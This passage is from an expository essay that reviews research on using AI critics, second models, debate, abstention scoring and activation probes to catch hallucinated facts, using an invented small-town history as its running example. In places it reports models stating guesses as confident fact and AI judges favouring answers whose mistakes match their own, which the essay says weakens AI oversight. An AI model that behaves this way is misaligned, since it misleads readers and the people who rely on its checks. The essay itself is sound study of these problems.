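The critic could do better by asking an indirect question, such as when the town celebrated its centenary. If the training text included a newspaper report of celebrations in 1943, the model may answer 1943, which conflicts with a founding in 1834. If it included no such report, the model will probably add a hundred years to 1834 and answer 1934, which doesn't test the founding date. The method therefore relies on the model having learned something related to the claim independently of the claim itself.

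There is some evidence that models do store related facts in this disconnected way. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) studied mistakes by gpt-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. It made the same mistakes however they phrased the prompt, and in different languages. But its answers were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information, so they doubted that the model had a single picture of the world behind its responses.

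A critic that asks for the founding year in other words, or in French, will probably get the same wrong year. It may not if it approaches the year from another direction, such as by asking which town was founded in 1843. Earlier research found that training a model on "A is B" doesn't teach it "B is A", which Davidson and colleagues mention as a likely contributing cause. The two kinds of question may therefore draw on different parts of the training text.

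Some models that reason before answering already carry out checks of this kind. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five Qwen3 models with and without explicit reasoning on passages that contained inserted errors. Reasoning improved detection on average. One passage described a Samsung television service as running on the webOS operating system. The critic recalled two related facts, that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen, whereas a critic checking the result of a lottery draw has no such facts to work from.

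A conflict between answers shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. It can arise even when the original claim is true, because the model may get the indirect question wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday problem could make both models and people more or less accurate, even when the problem seemed to need the same understanding. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) notes that models may give different dates for the same event. It offers ways to make answers consistent, but reports no effective way to make them both consistent and true. In the town history, a critic could remove the conflict by changing the centenary to 1934, which would make the text consistent but leave it with two wrong dates instead of one.

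So the second premise is right about false beliefs that affect every related answer, but too strong for other false beliefs. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors in historical writing come from each kind.

### The cost of false alarms

A critic that rejects true claims can make a text worse. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati showed this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), using problems that a computer can check exactly. They gave GPT-4 planning problems, the Game of 24, and puzzles in which connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged it in a separate request. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with the criticism in the prompt.

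GPT-4 performed worse with the critic than without one, because the critic rejected too many valid solutions. When a conventional program checked the solutions instead, performance rose substantially. Most of that gain remained even when the program gave no feedback and GPT-4 just answered the original prompt again until the program accepted a solution. Accurate verdicts therefore accounted for most of the gain, and detailed feedback added little. GPT-4 is an old model, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. Still, these puzzles take only a few simple steps to check, so a model won't necessarily verify answers well just because the task is easy to verify in principle.

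Suppose the critic in the earlier example of 1,000 claims accepts 82% of true claims and rejects 64% of false ones, the average rates for GPT 5.4 in the table above.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | 101 | 590 | 691 |
| Critic rejects | 179 | 130 | 309 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Deleting every rejected claim lowers the share of false claims from 28% to about 15%, but it also removes 130 true ones. If the model rewrites the rejected claims instead, the history improves only if more than 42% of the replacements are true, because 42% of the rejected claims were already true. That seems achievable for slips. For a guess such as the founder's name, a replacement is almost certain to be another wrong name, so it would be better to delete the name or mark it as unknown. The real numbers would probably be worse than these, since the 64% comes from figures that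 researchers had altered rather than from the model's own errors.

### When the critic agrees with the generator

Developers might prefer a critic that applies the same standards as the generator, because its objections are then less likely to be arbitrary. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured this agreement in ten models across 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to solve it. If it picks another option, it has contradicted itself. Agreement varied widely between models, but each model's verdicts on the same item were fairly stable. When a check was repeated five times, about 92% of the runs on average gave the most common result, so running the same critic again adds little.

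They then tested whether a model's agreement with itself was related to its rate of medical mistakes, using mistakes that physicians had validated. Models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of these mistakes, after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, each extra 0.1 of agreement went with about 12% higher odds of a mistake (an odds ratio of 1.116 in their logistic model).

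This seems to support the second premise only weakly. The link appears when comparing one model with another, and there were only ten models. Once the analysis allowed for differences between models, the estimate fell to 0.147, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The analysis therefore doesn't show that a model that is unusually consistent about triage is unusually likely to get triage wrong. Leaving out one of the twelve tests also weakened the link considerably. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate consistency from a general tendency to say yes, and they describe the result as an association, not a cause. The result still gives developers a reason not to choose a critic for its agreement with the generator.

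### Planted errors

A direct way to test critics is to insert errors into reliable text. Qiu and colleagues did this with Wikipedia passages and question-answer material, then asked 14 models whether each passage contained an error, allowing "yes", "no" or "uncertain". A correct verdict scored 1 and "uncertain" scored 0.5, so a critic that always answered "uncertain" would get 50%. On the English passages, without web search, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% and GPT 5.4 scored 71%. Most of the other models scored between 50% and 70%.

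Locating the error was harder. On a scale that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% and GPT 5.4 only 43%. Being told only that the town history contains a mistake somewhere is of limited use to an editor with no archive.

Qiu and colleagues also wrote descriptions of things that don't exist, which resemble the invented founder. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of the English descriptions, and GPT 5.4 for 92%. Both were among the models that never declined to judge a figure for Davidson and colleagues, who had asked for "true" or "false". The subjects were different, but the extra option is a plausible reason for the contrast, and it is easy to add to a critic's instructions. High scores on invented subjects can be misleading, though. Qwen3-8B scored 96% on them but 54% on the real passages, which suggests that it flagged most of what it read.

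Models that hallucinated less when writing also tended to locate the planted errors more accurately. That fits the second premise, since the same knowledge seems to serve both tasks. Across the 14 models, scores on planted errors also correlated strongly with scores on natural ones, but this only means that critics who do better on one kind tend to do better on the other. A model could still catch fewer than 85% of its own mistakes, since a planted error is rarely one of the critic's own false beliefs.

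The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model challenges a false statement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on false statements made from exam questions in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student or a professor mentioned the statement while asking for reading suggestions. The models generally challenged the statements less often when they weren't asked directly, although the two Qwen 3.5 models changed little. Across all seven models, only 65% of the replies to students and professors contained any challenge. Attributing a statement to a textbook reduced challenges more than attributing it to a friend.

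These errors came from users, so the test is about deference as much as knowledge. Still, the test suggests that asking a critic for general comments on the town history is a poor approach, because the critic may pass over an error that it would have flagged if asked "Is this true?" Even a challenge can be easy to miss, since in 29% of the replies to students and professors the model mixed it with praise or confirmation, often with the affirmation first.

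## Whether a second model makes different mistakes

Someone who doubts a model's verdict on a town history it wrote can ask a model from another company. The argument's third premise is that this won't help much, because the second model shares many of the first one's beliefs. Models do share mistakes, but how much a second opinion helps depends on how many they share.

### What independence would buy

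Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models each answer 1,000 historical questions and get 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong on 1% of the questions (0.1 × 0.1). If each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, the models give the same wrong answer on a tenth of those, or one question in 1,000.

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that two models share more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and the two give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, then the second model repeats the first's wrong answer on 30% of the questions that the first gets wrong.

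| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 30 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 9 | 20 |
| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With independent errors, the models agree on 811 answers, and one of these (about 0.1%) is false. With correlated errors, they agree on 880, and 30 of these (about 3.4%) are false. The correlation makes an agreed answer almost 28 times as likely to be false.

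The 3.4% error rate is still well below the 10% rate of one model alone. In the correlated case, the second model contradicts 70 of the first model's 100 errors and only 50 of its 900 right answers. Its agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 3.1, compared with 90 if the errors were independent. Its agreement would carry no information if it repeated about 94% of the first model's errors, the same rate at which it confirms right answers.

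The calculation requires two quantities: how often the second model is wrong when the first is wrong, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Most of the research is on the second.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of two public leaderboards. The one from Hugging Face covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

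When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

These chance levels assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is usually false. People who write exams try to include a plausible wrong answer, and two students who had never met would often both choose it. So shared training data need not explain the whole difference between 33% and 60%.

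The 60% also applies only to questions that both models get wrong, so it doesn't conflict with Tan and colleagues' much lower figure of 9.6%. Their figure is the share of one model's self-consistent errors that another model repeated just as consistently.

Choosing a critic from a different company helps only a little. In a regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and coming from the same company adds about 2 percentage points. Accuracy matters more, with the rate rising to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. This is not a reason to prefer an inaccurate critic, since an accurate one is wrong less often.

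Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to separate shared mistakes from the agreement that accuracy produces by itself. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions simply because both are usually right. The measure Goel and colleagues propose, called CAPA, corrects for this:

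CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is the agreement between two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they agree completely. In the invented example, expected agreement is 0.811 and observed agreement in the correlated case is 0.880, which gives a CAPA of 0.37.

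Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The study did not establish the cause. This result and Kim and colleagues' result come from models that are now old, but if the trend has continued, the third premise has become more accurate over time.

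They also ran a test closer to critique, in which nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The judge probably accepted many wrong answers from both.

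### Agreement that comes from the test format

Some of the overlap in models' errors on multiple-choice tests may come from a preference for certain answer letters rather than from beliefs about the world. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 questions four times each, moving the options to different letters each time. A model that lacks the knowledge should still miss the question when the letters change, whereas a model that prefers a letter should keep choosing that letter.

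Apart from overall skill, the letter of the correct option was the strongest pattern in which questions the models got right or wrong together. This pattern depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. When Ali counted an answer as right only if the model was right in all four orders, the remaining pattern was borderline statistically significant, and he traced it mainly to pairs of near-duplicate models.

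This is a good reason to be careful with multiple-choice results, but it doesn't explain away the 60%. Ali examined which questions models fail together, not which wrong option they choose. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared the wrong options chosen by GPT and Claude models. This exploratory comparison used a chance level adjusted for how often each answer comes up overall. For the two smaller of the three Claude models, the overlap was still greater than chance.

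Ali also reports that two large models flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 samples from Qwen2.5-7B itself did. He chose this analysis after seeing the data, so the result needs to be replicated, but it suggests that a second model can add information even when its errors overlap with the first model's.

### Voting and juries

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The models answered from memory, without web access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time, but a majority vote of all fifteen was right only 84.3% of the time. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

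Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is too strong. The fifteen models were right 75% of the time on average, and the vote did almost ten points better, beating eleven of them individually. It lost to the best model partly because weak models' votes counted as much as strong ones'. Someone who doesn't know which model is best for the history of a small town could still gain from a vote.

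The result does show that the errors were far from independent. If fifteen models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. The gap between 98% and 84% roughly measures the accuracy lost to correlated errors, including correlation that arises just because some questions are harder than others.

Their finding that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions is weak evidence for their conclusion that the group collectively knew the answers. With four options per question, fifteen models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

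*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Four models from different companies solved each problem without seeing one another's work, and the jury's answer was the most common one. Liu compared this with the most common answer among twelve samples from one of the four models, Qwen3-235B. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the jury was right 56.7% of the time and the single model's most common answer 36.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the jury led by only 2.6 points, which could easily be chance. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, it led by 2.4 points.

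A jury can't detect an error that every member makes in the same way. Liu calls the share of such questions the *shared-error floor* and gives a formula for it:

floor = s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

Here M is the number of models, p is the chance that a model answers a particular question correctly, and s is the chance that a model gives the most popular wrong answer when it is wrong. E is the average over questions. In the earlier example with two models, the average of (1 − p)² is 0.05 and s² is 0.6, so the floor is 3%. Under Liu's assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions, the floor would fall to about 0.9% with four such models.

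The table gives some of the floors that Liu measured. The last column, which follows from the other two, gives the minimum share of unanimous answers that are wrong. It is a minimum because a panel can't be unanimously right more often than it is right.

| Question set | Most common answer is right | Whole panel gives the same wrong answer | Minimum share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
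| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 70.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 73.4% | 4.0% | 5% |
| GPQA (science) | 36.9% | 3.0% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 45.8% | 14.3% | 24% |

Liu describes the floor as near zero in mathematics and higher in science, but the floor for OlympiadBench is higher than the one for GPQA. The AIME figure comes from only 30 problems. MMLU-Pro is the closest of these sets to history, and at least about a quarter of the unanimous answers on it were wrong. Liu's explanation, that the ten-option format forces wrong answers to coincide, is unconvincing because wrong answers should coincide less often when there are more options. The panel's accuracy of 46% is also surprisingly low for models of this class, so some of the apparent shared errors may be right answers that were marked wrong because of mistakes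 in the answer key or the grading.

The floor also varies between questions, which the average does not show. If all four models learned the town's founding year from copies of the same misprinted directory, p is close to 0 and s is close to 1 for that question. The formula then gives a floor close to 100%, and adding jurors would not lower it.

### Numbers instead of options

Models also share errors outside multiple choice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered 529 of these problems about 350 times each. The models could answer with any number, so no list of options could lead them to the same mistake.

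The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its average error on this problem + the rest

Averaging many answers from one model removes only the last part. The middle part accounted for about 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors, so averaging could remove little. Averaging thirty answers reduced a model's error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each problem.

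A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent answers:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Across problems, the errors in answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, and thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Using different models is therefore only slightly better than sampling the same model repeatedly.

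When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than for teams that each used only one of the models. However, none of the 4,928 combinations they tried was significantly better than a team that used only the most accurate model. Removing suspect questions made little difference, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main explanation.

An estimate is not quite the same as a remembered fact, and these models are small. The result applies best to a figure like the town's population in 1900, if the census was in no model's training data. Each model would have to estimate the population from information about similar towns, and two models could easily reach similar wrong figures. The result applies less well to the founding year, where a critic would use the disagreement between 1834 and 1843 rather than average them.

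### From exam questions to a town history

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice exams, including that of Goel and colleagues, who acknowledge this. The format probably exaggerates how often models share a guess, because a model that answers wrongly can only pick one of three or so wrong options, one of which the examiner wrote to be tempting. If the question is open-ended, such as who founded a town, a model that doesn't know can write any surname that suits the period, so two models will rarely guess the same one.

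When both models learned a false belief from the same pages, the multiple-choice format doesn't exaggerate their overlap and could hide some of it, because seeing 1843 among the options might lead one model to the right year. So a figure such as 60% shouldn't be applied directly to history. The overlap should be much lower for guesses and much higher for widely copied mistakes, and nobody seems to have measured either on historical writing.

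Models also do worse when they have to write the answer themselves. The best model answered 90% of the multiple-choice questions on Colombian law correctly, but on the free-text questions no model scored above about 0.45 out of 1 for agreement with the experts' answers. The two scores measure different things, but an expert-validated multiple-choice test doesn't show how reliable the same models' written answers will be.

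Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, give direct evidence that a second model helps with open answers, at least short ones. They sampled answers to factual questions from two models and measured how much the first model's answers differed from one another and from the second model's answers. The score is a weighted average of these two differences, much like the combination of probes that Tan and colleagues used, and a high score marks a likely hallucination.

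The researchers first trained a neural network to extract as much as possible from the first model's samples alone, and found that existing methods already performed almost as well. Adding the second model's answers clearly improved detection, in some cases even when the second model was weaker.

Suppose the first model always gives 1834 as the founding year and the second always gives 1843. The difference within the first model is 0 and the difference between the models is 1, so with equal weights the score is 0.5. Comparing the models gives a reason to doubt the first model's answer, which sampling that model alone would never do. But the score would be the same whichever model was right, so it doesn't show which year is correct.

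Xue and colleagues also propose a version that uses the second model only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent. If they are very consistent, the method accepts them. That saves computation on average, but it would accept 1834 without using the second model. For history, it would make more sense to use some of the second model's computation to check claims that the first model repeats every time, since sampling can't catch those errors.

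Comparing whole histories is harder than comparing short answers, because two models may agree on the general story and differ on the details. In Sand's test, Gemini and ChatGPT both put the schoolgirl in the battle but invented different details. A reader who compared only the main claim would have missed those differences, which were good reason to doubt both answers.

On interpretations such as the railway claim, models may agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models read tutoring conversations and diagnosed why pupils had failed at mathematics, making 100 judgements each. Measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with one another at 0.755 to 0.781 but with the consensus of human annotators at only 0.524 to 0.597. The sample is small, and a human consensus can be wrong too,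 but something similar could plausibly happen with the railway claim. Several models might give the same standard explanation of the town's growth, while a historian who had read the local records gave another.

### Changing the method of checking

A second check can differ from the first in method as well as in model. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that rewrites a solution as a series of small steps. Each step must have a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate model judges then check whether the justification accounts for everything that changed in that step. A *holistic* judge, by contrast, reads the whole solution and gives one verdict.

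On 185 expert-level problems, the system approved 105 answers, and 91.4% of them were right. Holistic judges were about as accurate when they approved a similar number, but they mostly failed on different problems. Both methods failed on 14% to 36% of the problems where at least one did. This is encouraging, but the system approved only nine wrong answers, so the overlap figures depend on very few cases.

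The researchers also inserted errors into 95 proofs. The step-by-step judges caught 94.7% of the errors and the holistic judges caught 83.2%. Most of the difference came from hidden premises, where the step-by-step judges caught 90.6% and the holistic judges caught 62.5%. The step-by-step judges also caught more of the invented citations (100% to 90%), but the two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems.

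A similar check could improve the part of the history about the railway. Suppose the text says that the line opened in 1868, that the population then doubled, and that the railway therefore made the town prosper. If this argument were written out in steps, the last step would need the premise that the town would not have grown anyway, and a critic could point out that nothing in the text supports that premise. The method would help less with the founding year, because "Founded in 1834" contains no hidden premise and a citation to the county directory would be genuine.

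### When debate helps

Debate gives the second model a more active role. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. The debaters are meant to point out flaws that the judge would not have found alone.

Debate between models that have no new evidence mostly produces agreement. Fortuna and Bertalanič let models see each other's estimates and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error that the models shared on each problem hardly changed. Models that revised their answers without seeing other models' answers improved at least as much. The added agreement therefore gives a reader almost no more reason to trust the final answers.

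An earlier experiment worked better because the judge could rely on some of what the debaters presented. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted, which the system checked against the text. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Training the debaters to win made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate.

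The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Training the consultant to be more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate. Before the judge was adjusted, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was defending the right answer only half the time. Showing the judge separate arguments for both answers closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so more of the benefit came from hearing both sides than from the rebuttals.

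These models are old, and the set-up favoured debate because one side always had the right answer. In a debate about the town's founder, both sides might be defending invented names. Checking a quotation also shows only that the words are in the source, not that they support the debater's claim. In one published transcript, a debater quotes a character's plan to have many children as proof that her family are missionaries.

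Experiments in 2026 tested debate with newer models on code, mathematics and logic problems, using a judge weaker than the debaters. One model proposed a solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in most of the stronger pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It did not help the weakest judges, which tended to summarise the critic's arguments without checking them. As in the earlier experiment, rebuttals added little.

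Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. In one pairing of Qwen models, the judge's recall, averaged over right and wrong solutions, was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is probably due to problem difficulty, since a good critic tends to be wrong on harder problems. The judge and critic also always came from the same model family, so they may have shared weaknesses that a judge from another family would not have.

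When the critic was right, it could often give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. A critic of the town history can do the same only if it can direct the judge to an accessible document that gives the year, such as the charter. Otherwise it can only assert that the year is 1843, and a judge that has learned 1834 will probably reject the correction.

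## What a model's confidence and internal states reveal

The argument's fourth premise is that no other practical signal exists. The easiest place to look for one is inside the model that wrote the town history, because it has already computed the probabilities and activations behind "founded in 1834" by the time the words appear. Using them requires neither an archive nor a second model.

### When it pays to abstain

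*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gave a 70% chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces results from an OpenAI test in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs.

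Even perfect calibration is little help in judging any one claim. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 claims with 95% confidence in each, about five will be false, and the confidence doesn't distinguish them from the true ones.

*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can only help. In 2025 Adam Kalai and three colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Exams for people have long used such penalties, and the main novelty was to tell the model about them. If p is the model's confidence and L is the penalty, then

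expected score = p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering gives a higher expected score only when p is above L/(1 + L). For a penalty of L = 3, the threshold is 75%. The table applies the rule to the invented town, using made-up confidence levels.

| Claim | Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's name (a guess) | 2% | 0.02 | −2.92 | −8.80 |
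| Population of 3,100 in 1900 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Founded in 1834 (false) | 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mill fire in 1871 (true) | 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, even the founder's name is worth guessing. With a penalty of 3, the model gets a better expected score by leaving the name out. But the false founding year, 1834, still has a positive expected score, equal to that of the true date of the fire. Leaving out 1834 would improve the expected score only if the penalty were above 19, and the model would then leave out the date of the fire as well.

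### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two causes. One is the initial training. A model's probabilities can double as a test of validity, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid statements / false statements) − δ

In this formula, the error rate in judging is measured on an even mix of valid statements and random false ones, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that ordinary training tends to keep small. If the training text doesn't contain someone's birthday, the model can only judge proposed dates at random, so its error rate is about one half. The fraction is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The formula then implies that the model will nearly always be wrong when it gives a date. A related result is that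 the model's hallucination rate on facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text.

The other cause is how developers test models afterwards. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

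This account explains the founder's name well but the founding year poorly, because the theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and the model learned 1834 from a misprint. The 2025 paper lists copied errors as a further cause of hallucination but does not treat them formally. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as anything that the source of the training text contains, whether or not it is true. Under that definition, 1834 counts as a fact if the source includes the misprinted directory.

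Better scoring may also not be enough, even for guesses. Goodfire suggests that a model may not treat a request as one for facts, since people also ask models for fiction, or that its internal check on a fact may have too little influence on what it writes. Giving credit for abstaining on a test would not by itself fix either problem.

Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard. The safeguard had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, it reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject it. When the question included the credit for abstaining, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty. These results show that scoring affects which methods look good, but not that leaderboards caused the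 guessing. The safeguard also only checks whether two samples are consistent, so it would accept a repeated answer such as 1834.

Without the safeguard, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than 75% of their answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

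Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, likewise found that prompting alone didn't make small open models reliable at predicting which questions they could answer. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of four Qwen3 models, on a scale where 1 is perfect, from about 0.5 to between 0.75 and 0.80 in mathematics, and from about 0.45 to between 0.57 and 0.67 in science. The training rewarded a model for predicting whether its own repeated attempts would match a known answer, so applying it to the history of a small town would require someone to find known answers first.

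### How often 2026 models guess

The website Live in the Future reports "hallucination rates" for three 2026 models on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test of factual knowledge: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These must be shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, because GPT-5.5 also answered 57% of all questions correctly. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrong and abstained on only 6%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score about −54 points per 100 questions.

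These figures need some caution. The site reports the test second-hand and wrongly concludes that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one, when its own numbers imply about 0.65. Its accuracy figures for the other two models are approximate, and newer models have since come out. Still, the gap between 36% and 86% suggests that a model's tendency to guess depends heavily on how developers train it, so an editor could get fewer invented founders by choosing the generator carefully.

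### How a truth probe works

A model can write a guess as fluently as a fact, but its activations may differ in the two cases. A probe that looks for this difference takes four steps to build:

1. Collect many claims and label each one true or false using a reliable source.
2. Run the model on each claim and record the activations at a chosen layer, for instance at the claim's last token. This gives a long list of numbers, h.
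3. Fit a classifier that turns the list into a probability. A simple one is P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the output matches the labels as well as possible. The language model itself doesn't change.
4. Test the classifier on claims that were not used to fit it.

The labels refer to truth, but the probe can only detect some internal state that tends to go with true claims. The activations depend only on the text and on what the model learned in training, so finding the town's charter would not change them.

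One such state is uncertainty. When a model is uncertain about a founder's name, it picks one of many names with similar probabilities. The text shows only that name, but a probe may detect traces of the uncertainty in the activations. A probe can therefore expose a guess stated as fact without the need for more samples.

A false belief is harder to detect because the model may process the false claim "founded in 1834" in much the same way as the true claim "the mill burned in 1871". The probe might catch the error only if something else in the training text left a trace that conflicts with 1834, such as the newspaper report of a centenary in 1943.

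It is hard to tell which state a probe has learned to detect, because most claims a model is sure of are also true. Errors that the model repeats with confidence are the most informative test. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, probes kept much of their accuracy on such errors, while token probabilities did little better than chance. The probes probably detected more than uncertainty about the answer, because token probabilities should also have revealed that uncertainty.

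### Whether probes work on new subjects

Nobody is likely to have thousands of labelled claims about one small town, so a probe for checking its history would have to be trained on other subjects. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, or the reverse, accuracy hardly fell on errors that varied between samples but fell noticeably on repeated ones. A probe trained on other subjects should therefore be better at detecting an invented founder whose name changes between samples than a false founding year that the model repeats.

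Yang and colleagues report that their trained self-assessment carried over to new domains and datasets. They tested it mainly in mathematics and science, where a model can often judge a question's difficulty from its form. But a question about a founding year looks much the same whether or not the model has learned the right answer.

### Goodfire's probes

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (February 2026) used probes on long answers that more closely resemble a town history. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model from Google, wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 prompts from Longfact++, a collection of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, then extracted about 5 million checkable claims and looked each one up on the web twice. It marked 65% of them as supported and 23% as unsupported. For the other 12%, it found too little information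 or its two verdicts conflicted.

The researchers used Gemma's activations to train four probes:

- The localization probe finds the claims in a text.
- The classification probe estimates the chance that a claim is unsupported.
- The correction probe estimates whether a proposed correction is successful.
- The retraction probe estimates whether the model has properly withdrawn a claim without replacing it.

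The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. In the full system, which also had to find the claims, 85% of the flagged claims were hallucinations, but the probes caught only 56% of all hallucinations.

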